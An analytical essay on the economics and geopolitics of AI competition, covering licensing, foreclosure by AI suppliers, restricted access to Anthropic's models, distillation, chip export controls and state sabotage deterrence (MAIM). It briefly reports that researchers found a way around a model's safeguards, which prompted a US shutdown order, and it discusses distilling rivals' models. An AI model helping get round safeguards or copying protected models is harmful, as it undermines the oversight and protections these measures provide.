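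Competitors rarely license innovations to each other, and Hsu and Wang mention several reasons. A buyer can't judge a method's value before seeing the details, the seller may reveal other research, and it is hard to check how the buyer uses the method. They also show that owners who reward managers partly for sales make competition fiercer. In the example, a fixed-fee licence would then be profitable only for savings below about 7.3.

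### Buying a technology to keep it from others

A firm may pay for a technology just to keep it from rivals. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Suppose a monopolist with a unit cost of 60 earns 400, and a newcomer could enter the market by patenting a different method with the same cost. If the newcomer entered, each firm would earn 178. The patent is therefore worth 178 to the newcomer but 222 to the monopolist, whose profit would otherwise fall from 400 to 178. The monopolist outbids the newcomer, even if it never uses the method.

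Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that this result assumes nobody can sell the patent later. If the firms can trade it, the more efficient researcher wins the patent, and one firm then buys out the other. Customers still face a monopoly, but the original monopolist has no special advantage in the race for the patent.

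Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, finds the opposite when the outcome of research is uncertain. The monopolist invests less than the challenger and wins less often. Suppose a method with a unit cost of 20 would give whoever finds it the whole market, worth 1,600. Compared with a period in which nobody finds it, the challenger gains 1,600 but the monopolist gains only 1,200, because it already earns 400. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in earlier models, where research is fully predictable, even a tiny lead can be enough to keep a rival from competing.

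AI research is uncertain, so Reinganum's result is probably the better guide to a race between labs. But a company faces much less uncertainty when it buys a start-up whose method has already worked, so Gilbert and Newbery's argument may explain takeovers better than it explains research spending.

### Raising a rival's costs

A firm that can't keep a rival out may still be able to raise the rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive a rival out of the market. Higher costs make the rival produce less right away, so the firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if the rival stays. The firm could, for example, persuade suppliers to boycott the rival, or lobby for a compulsory product standard that it already meets.

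Suppose both firms in the licensing example have a unit cost of 60, and a new standard adds 2 to one firm's cost and 10 to the other's. The first firm's profit rises from 178 to 235 despite its higher cost. The second firm's profit falls to 54, and customers pay 77.3 instead of 73.3. In this market, a firm gains from any rule that adds more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own.

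Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, also study "overbuying", in which a firm buys more of an input than it needs so that rivals have to pay more. An AI company could try this with chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, so rivals would struggle to find another source. However, outsiders would find it hard to tell overbuying from preparing for growth.

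Critics doubt that firms often succeed at shutting rivals out. A 1990 Cato Institute critique calls theories of such exclusion no more valid than theories of predatory pricing, which most economists had abandoned by then.

### AI suppliers that compete with their customers

Many AI companies sell software developers access to their models and also sell applications that compete with those developers' products. This creates an opportunity for foreclosure, in which a supplier excludes competitors by refusing or degrading an input they need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an AI supplier that can give its own application faster or more reliable service than its rivals receive.

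Suppose the supplier slows its service to a rival's coding tool, and 100 of the tool's users switch to the supplier's own tool. If each brings in $10 of profit a month, the supplier gains $1,000 a month. If the rival also moves some of its business to another AI company, costing the supplier $800 a month in access fees, the supplier is still $200 a month better off. If each new user brought in only $7 of profit, the supplier would be $100 a month worse off.

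In the model, a supplier discriminates more when it earns a high margin on its own application and when the AI accounts for more of an application's quality. It discriminates less when customers leave more readily and when access fees are high, because it then loses more revenue with each customer who leaves. Software that lets developers switch easily between AI models therefore protects them from discrimination.

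A supplier may also treat everyone equally at first and let the service get worse once customers have built products around its model. If a customer could earn $2,000 with another supplier but would have to spend $500 to switch, the first supplier can degrade the service until the customer earns only $1,500.

Besanson applies the model to several companies using data from April 2026. On a scale of service quality from 0 to 1, the estimated gap between a company's own application and its rivals' is 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, which brought in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. These figures are illustrative, because Besanson chose several inputs by judgement and did not measure actual differences in service. They are also hard to reproduce. With the baseline values given for Google, the model's formula yields a gap of at most about 0.05,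 rather than 0.27.

The model has only one supplier, whereas real developers can choose among several. Akimitsu measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for the use of leading AI models is near 1,150, about the same as for nine firms of equal size. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. A developer may still find it hard to switch suppliers if its product depends on features of one particular AI model.

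In April, there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool, Claude Code, over competing tools that use its models. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Customers could not have told such a move from an ordinary shortage of capacity. Besanson proposes a better test, in which auditors repeatedly send identical requests through a company's own application and its service for developers over several months.

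### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

A supplier can also keep its best model from most customers. Besanson describes this with two numbers. The first, the tier gap, is the difference in capability between the best model and the public one, divided by the best model's capability. The second is the share of paying customers who can't use the best model. As long as both are above zero, increasing either makes exclusion more profitable.

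When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only about 12 partners, through its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. Besanson estimates a tier gap of 25–40% in cybersecurity and says about 95% of paying customers had no access. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.38, which is above the 0.2 threshold at which Besanson thinks regulators should require an explanation.

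Anthropic said it restricted the model because criminals could use it for cyberattacks. Besanson would accept a restriction as a genuine safety measure if the supplier publishes its reasons, includes everyone with a comparable need, and sets out the conditions for a wider release. Besanson thinks Anthropic did all three in April. Its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

Later events mostly fit the safety explanation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public version of the model in June, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Its safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model. Access then widened, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered that month. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply to use the latest restricted version.

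The restricted version has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. The two differ mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where misuse would be most dangerous. A company that mainly wanted to hold back competitors would have more reason to restrict coding, where its own products compete with its customers'.

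The restrictions can still benefit Anthropic commercially. Its security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, and a competing security company needs Anthropic's approval to use the same model. In June, when most customers' questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, Anthropic's own researchers were investigating possible drug designs they had made with Mythos 5.

A profitable restriction can also be good for society. In the licensing example with a unit cost of 20, exclusion leaves the firms and their customers 444 worse off in total. But if a licence carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing more than about 44,400, exclusion would be better for society, even if the owner cared only about profit.

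### Copying, contract terms and internal models

A competitor with access to a model may be able to copy some of its abilities by distillation (training another model on its outputs). An ordinary customer pays for each use, as with a royalty, but a company that distils a model can stop paying once it has its own version. In the licensing example with a unit cost of 40, if the rival could copy the method after paying the innovator just 50, the innovator's profit would fall from 844 under the royalty to 450, while the rival's would rise from 44 to 350.

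When Fable 5's safeguards detect a likely attempt at distillation, they send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries through distillation, and that someone could release the copies without proper safeguards. But distillation would hurt Anthropic's business even if every copy were safe. Its measures against distillation are therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than its restrictions on cybersecurity.

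AI companies' terms of service also commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models. These terms are easy to write, but they work only if the supplier can detect a breach. They go further than safety requires when they apply to competitors with strong safeguards. Besanson's proposed rules would let large suppliers prevent abuse but not impose terms that handicap rivals. Under these rules, a ban on unsafe copying would be easier to justify than a ban on building competing models.

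A company that keeps its best model for internal use excludes all its customers. It gives up sales, but it can use the model to develop the next one before rivals have anything comparable. A shortage of chips makes this more attractive, because an AI company that sells access usually has to supply computing power it could have used for research. By contrast, a manufacturer can license a method to a rival that produces in its own factories.

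Safety may also justify holding a model back, for example until the company finishes testing it. But if the company uses the model for its own research in the meantime, it still extends its lead. Anthropic has experimented with waiting 14 days before using a new model to develop stronger ones. This gives up a little of that advantage, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than withholding the model only from customers.

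### Agreements that could keep newcomers out

Leading companies can also act together to exclude others. An agreement to slow down would not normally shut outsiders out, because it gives them a chance to catch up, just as a cartel's high prices help firms outside it. Akimitsu counts about a dozen providers of leading models, so customers would have alternatives if only a few companies slowed down. But the critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite worry about government intervention, which could bind newcomers too.

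Suppose two established firms and a newcomer all have a unit cost of 60, but the newcomer would also have to spend 50 a year on getting started. With three firms in the market, each earns 100 a year before start-up spending, so the newcomer enters. If a law makes every firm pay 60 a year for safety audits, the newcomer would lose 10 a year, so it stays out. With only two firms in the market, each earns 178 before paying for audits and 118 after, compared with 100 if the newcomer had entered without the law. Both established firms would therefore gain from the law even if the audits did nothing for safety.

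A law could avoid this by exempting newcomers until their systems become dangerous. In the example, the newcomer would then enter, and each established firm would earn only 100 − 60 = 40. A company that supports audits even with this exemption is probably not trying to keep newcomers out.

Supporters of strict rules can also reply that keeping newcomers out reduces the risk of disaster, because most racing models predict that the risk rises with the number of competitors. Customers would pay for the added safety through higher prices, 73.3 instead of 70 in the example. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the newcomer's system would be, so the argument is stronger for restricting new frontier labs than for restricting companies that build ordinary applications.

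Competition law is generally stricter about agreements between rivals than about a single company's decision to slow down or refuse a licence. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). That would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. The consumers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

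Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

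Sincere concern about safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. But section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company may slow down because it sees the other doing so, without any agreement between them. Such restraint would be easier to defend in court, but companies may need to talk to decide what speed is safe and how to check that everyone complies. A narrow waiver could allow those talks while keeping it illegal to fix prices or shut out newcomers.

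## Governments that deny rivals chips and models

A company normally shuts out a rival only when doing so raises its own profit. A state may accept a financial loss to shut out a rival, because a stronger rival can threaten it, demand more in negotiations or win a war. The state cares partly about its power relative to the rival's, so a loss can leave it better off if the rival loses more.

### When denial is worth its cost

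Suppose a state refuses to sell its rival something, such as advanced chips. Let L be what the state gives up, including export profits and taxes, and D what the rival loses by going without. If the state puts a weight of w on each unit the rival loses, denial changes its payoff by

w × D − L

A state therefore gains from denial if w is larger than L/D. A state that cares only about its own wealth has a w of 0. One with a w of 1 would accept any loss smaller than its rival's. w may be negative when the other state is an ally, since a weaker ally is less useful in a war.

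In a hypothetical example, chip sales earn the state 5 a year, and the rival gains 20 a year from the chips after paying for them. If w is 0.5, a ban gains the state 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 a year. Each further row of the table adds a factor that reduces this gain.

| | Rival's loss (D) | State's own loss (L) | Value of the ban if w is 0.5 | Ban pays if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has no way round the ban | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
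| It makes up 40% of the loss with weaker, smuggled or rented chips | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Its own chip industry grows faster, which is worth 3 | 9 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| The state's allies start buying elsewhere, which costs the state 1 | 9 | 6 | −1.5 | 0.67 |

A state with a w of 1 would still gain 3 in the last row. So people who agree on every effect of a ban can disagree about whether to impose it because they disagree about how threatening the rival is.

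### Chip controls from 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US government stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and later extended the controls to countries from which chips might reach China. Few companies can supply the equipment and parts needed to make advanced AI chips. According to Akimitsu, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

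Chinese companies found substitutes anyway. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that US officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. The officials also relied too much on limits to the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or let buyers adjust after the sale. In September 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from getting past 14 to 16 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

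Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could legally sell in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. When the US government began to require licences for another, the H20, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

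In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips, capped the computing power most other countries could import, and almost completely shut out countries under a US arms embargo. It was also the first US rule to control the weights of AI models. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

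Exporters generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026.

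The announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used this uncertainty to buy advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, stated in guidance that such sales had needed a licence since 2023.

Meanwhile, President Trump had loosened the controls. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and on 15 January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sellers have to certify that enough chips remain for US customers and have the chips tested in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's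 *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that the chips would presumably incur a 25% import tariff when they enter the country for testing.

A tariff makes selling more attractive to a state that cares about relative power. If the buyer in the table's first row had to pay an extra 4, the sale would bring the state 9 and the rival 16. With a w of 0.5, the ban would be worth 8 − 9 = −1, so the state would sell. But if both states had a w of 1, they could not agree on a price, because each would insist on gaining more than the other.

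### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models already in use, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone, including customers who used them through large cloud platforms.

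The order followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The fear was that attackers could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. Based on what the government had told it, Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* says the order came at least partly from a suspicion that Chinese groups could use American models to attack US infrastructure.

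The order's legal basis was also new. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, but it applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

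On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, the broadcaster DW reports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The order was an inefficient way to weaken a rival. Most of the customers who lost access were probably in the United States or friendly countries, where w is zero or negative. Chinese attackers could still use other models, and they lost little if Anthropic was right about the method. The order makes more sense as an emergency measure by officials who believed the safeguards had failed and did not yet know how badly.

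### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still use advanced US chips legally by renting them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipments. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them this way. It adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading its Chinese customers among them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90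 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence regardless of who their customers are, because BIS thinks chips could be diverted from those countries.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is low compared with the clusters of 100,000 processors that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the working unit of frontier AI.

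The Chinese company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model improved by the same amount as before, a 12-month gap would halve Moonshot's rate of progress and put it another six months behind every year. But a longer gap might also bring bigger improvements, so Moonshot could fall behind more slowly.

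Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source blames the delay partly on American companies' better protection against distillation, and expects the new rule to push the release into 2027. The delay began before the rule took effect, so it is weak evidence about the effect of restricting chips. In the same month, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large, which would be another way to compensate for having less computing power.

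The US and its partners may lose less from the rule than the rent Chinese customers no longer pay. Data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour in November. If lost Chinese demand caused the fall, the rule made computing power cheaper for American AI companies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

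The most careful comparison concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Another asked them to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

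| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that the model used to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 still scored 32% on the V8 test, which gives partial credit, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from those models.

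Broader estimates put China much closer to the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models, once 12 to 14 months, has shrunk to two or three. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Amodei's estimate allows for a somewhat longer US lead.

These numbers can all be right, since a model can come close on common benchmarks and still fail at long, difficult tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain part of the difference. American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would have fewer such examples to learn from. But the cyber gap is shrinking as well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British institute's tests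 of two earlier Chinese models showed that open-weight models had gained on closed ones during 2026.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence that chip controls have failed, although critics of the controls often treat the small gap as proof that they have. According to a report that KIberblick cites, Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the model's development. Nobody yet knows what the Chinese company that built it could do without rented American chips.

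### China's response

The controls also seem to have encouraged Chinese developers to build on open models, which no foreign government can switch off. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied ("forked") language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy events, Chinese projects each gained 0.143 more forks a week (about one every seven weeks), compared with 0.012 for American projects. The rise was sharpest around controls that directly limited access to chips.

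After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less computing power, such as model compression. Both changes fit the idea that denial makes a rival look for substitutes, but neither proves it, because China had promoted open-source software since at least 2015 and developers everywhere have a reason to save on computing. Z.AI and Moonshot became more open during these years, and in 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development of AI.

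Openness helped Chinese models spread abroad. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese and American scientists work with these models at broadly similar rates. US patents rarely mention them, though companies may avoid naming a Chinese model in a legal document even when they use one. The think tank CEPA says that China now has a larger share of the global AI market than the United States. Such rankings depend heavily on what is measured, because a free model can have many users but bring in little money.

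China can also deny inputs to the United States, so each side has leverage over the other's controls. In October 2025, China announced export controls on rare earths, which are important in electronics and magnets. A few weeks later, it suspended them and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. In return, the US suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies until November 2026, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes.

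China's leverage could erode in the same way as America's. China produces almost all the world's gallium, but Akimitsu points out that gallium is a by-product of ordinary aluminium ore. Other countries lack the refineries but could build them if they expected China to cut them off.

### Allies look for a fallback

The June shutdown hurt countries that the United States did not want to weaken. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. At the G7, governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

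Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Building a rival to the best AI models would be much harder, because a country would have to keep doing it. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But a given level of performance gets cheaper to reproduce, because better algorithms halve the computing it needs about every eight months. On these trends, matching a year-old frontier model costs about a tenth as much as training a new one, and matching a two-year-old one about 1%. A middle-sized country could therefore afford to stay one or two years behind, if it could find the researchers.

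Most national AI programmes still depend on the United States. About 70% of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The European Union plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it will have to import the chips. The United Arab Emirates got American support for a huge data-centre campus by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Selling on these terms brought the US revenue and influence over the Emirates, which it would have given up by refusing.

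Running an open-weight model on domestic machines is a cheaper fallback, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The model should be good enough for much everyday security work, such as checking code and sorting logs, but may not keep up with attackers who use the best models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will choose Chinese AI over American because they fear another cut-off.

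That fallback also has political risks. In July, after reports that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 179 start-up founders and companies objected, followed by a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them. A government with both could keep using an existing model after a ban, but it would have no right to the next one.

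### Buying time or losing leverage

Supporters of chip controls can accept that China will eventually replace American chips, as long as the delay comes when it matters most. Suppose a state gains 6 a year from denial for three years, then loses 4 every year after that because its rival has built a better industry of its own. If the state values each year at 90% of the one before, the gains are worth 16.3 today and the losses 29.2, so denial is a mistake. At 70%, the gains are worth 13.1 and the losses only 4.6. The break-even point is about 84%. A government that expects the next few years to settle who leads in AI would put little weight on what comes later. That would be reasonable in Sytsma's simulations, where self-improving AI often makes an early lead permanent.

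The delay could also make the race safer. If all Chinese companies slowed to half speed, as Moonshot expects to, American ones could do the same without losing any of their lead. Amodei and Lifland both want to use the lead in a similar way. But a longer lead reduces the danger only if American companies slow down, which the export rules do not require. A longer lead could also tempt China to race while the US holds back, as the laggard sometimes does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

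Opponents doubt that the delay will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and would put more effort into regulating it at home.

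A ban can also reduce the leverage that comes from a rival's dependence on American chips. If China could do 40% of its AI work without them, a complete cut-off would threaten the other 60%. If a ban led China to build an industry that could do 80%, a cut-off would threaten only 20%, and an offer to resume sales in return for a safety agreement would also be worth less. Resuming sales might not restore the leverage. The US has tightened, loosened and tightened its controls again within two years, so Chinese buyers have good reason to develop their own chips even while they can get American ones.

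The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly they can do so, and the November rule should provide better evidence than anything before it. If Moonshot's next major model comes in mid-2027 or later and is further behind the American ones, limited access to chips was still holding China back. If it comes on time and keeps up, the US will have lost sales and allies' trust while delaying China very little, unless Moonshot has found another way to get American chips.

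## Sabotage and attack before a rival pulls ahead

Export controls keep new chips and models from a rival but don't take away the ones it already has. A state that still expects to fall behind could sabotage the rival's AI projects or start a war while its chances of winning are good. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off, but they may still fail to agree on one.

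### Why a good deal can fail

In an earlier example, one party blocked a profitable new system because the other could later have broken its promise to share the gains. States have the same problem, since no court can enforce their promises. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

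*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a shift in power can also ruin a deal, even if striking first brings no advantage. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 units a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the income from then on, but the war reduces it to 90 units a year. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year and a 30% chance from next year on.

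1. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 a year, or 630 in total. The rising state can expect 270.
2. A lasting split of 65 and 35 would be better for both, since they would get 650 and 350.
3. From next year, the rising state could expect 63 a year from a war, so it would no longer accept 35. The declining state would get at most 37.
4. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 units this year, the declining state could get at most 100 + 9 × 37 = 433 by waiting.

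The declining state therefore attacks, although both know that the 65–35 split would be better. For patient states in a dispute with no end, Powell's condition for such an attack is

shift in the chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction of the income that war destroys. If war destroys 10%, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

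The speed of the shift matters too. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by 5 points a year, from 30% in the first year to 75% in the tenth, it could take nothing for the first three years and gradually more after that, and neither side would ever do better by fighting. AI that quickly improves itself is more worrying than steady growth because it could change the odds before the two sides can adjust their terms.

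A first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme beliefs about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

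### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage can do far less harm than war to the state that carries it out, so a much smaller shift in power can make it worthwhile. In the example, delaying the shift by a year would be worth about 36 to the declining state, because it could still expect 63 from a war that year instead of 27. An operation with a 50% chance of causing that delay would be worthwhile if the state's expected losses from it, including from retaliation, were less than 18.

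In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using states' incentive to sabotage a rival's AI project as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy enough to disrupt.

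For the threat to work, each side has to be able to do three things:

- **See** enough of the other's projects to recognise a bid for dominance, through spying or agreed inspections.
- **Hit** a project with a measured response. The options range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would endanger fewer civilians.
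- **Communicate** which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate, so that the other side does not mistake a limited operation for the start of a war.

How often sabotage must succeed to deter a state depends on how much damage it does. Suppose dominance is worth 40 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage only makes the project fail, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time to deter the state. If it also does damage worth 30, a success rate of 43% is enough.

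In one respect, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage may still prevent the rival from dominating, while a nuclear counterstrike can't bring back the cities the victim has already lost.

The harm from sabotage also falls only on the racing state. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region*, much as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do, that fear of a shared catastrophe does not stop a race if the danger to a state is the same whether or not it races. A threat of sabotage could still stop it. If coming first is worth 10 to a state and the threatened sabotage would mean a loss of 12, the state does better to wait.

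### When both sides sabotage anyway

Deterrence also requires each state to leave its rival alone as long as the rival does not seek dominance. Root's June 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race in which the United States and China would not show this restraint. In the basic version, they play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. A state that gave up its bid for dominance would still be sabotaged, so the threat would give it no reason to hold back.

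Root then adds "wonder weapons" that could follow a breakthrough in AI, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which usually make cooperation easier. Fearon's gunslingers suggest that this may be because the threat of future retaliation does little to deter an attack if one successful move could leave the rival unable to retaliate.

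The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AI to more actors, and loss of control over it. The two states could then have a reason to work together to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Tan's shared catastrophe gives them no such reason, because neither side can reduce the risk by waiting. Shared danger can support an agreement only if the states believe their own restraint would reduce the danger.

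### Is dominance likely enough to fight over?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a state would gain by winning the race. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. They then lower the payoff when both states race, to account for the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. The last column below adds a threat of sabotage that lowers a state's payoff by 1 if it races alone.

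| Payoff to a state | Case for racing | Revised payoffs | With a threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

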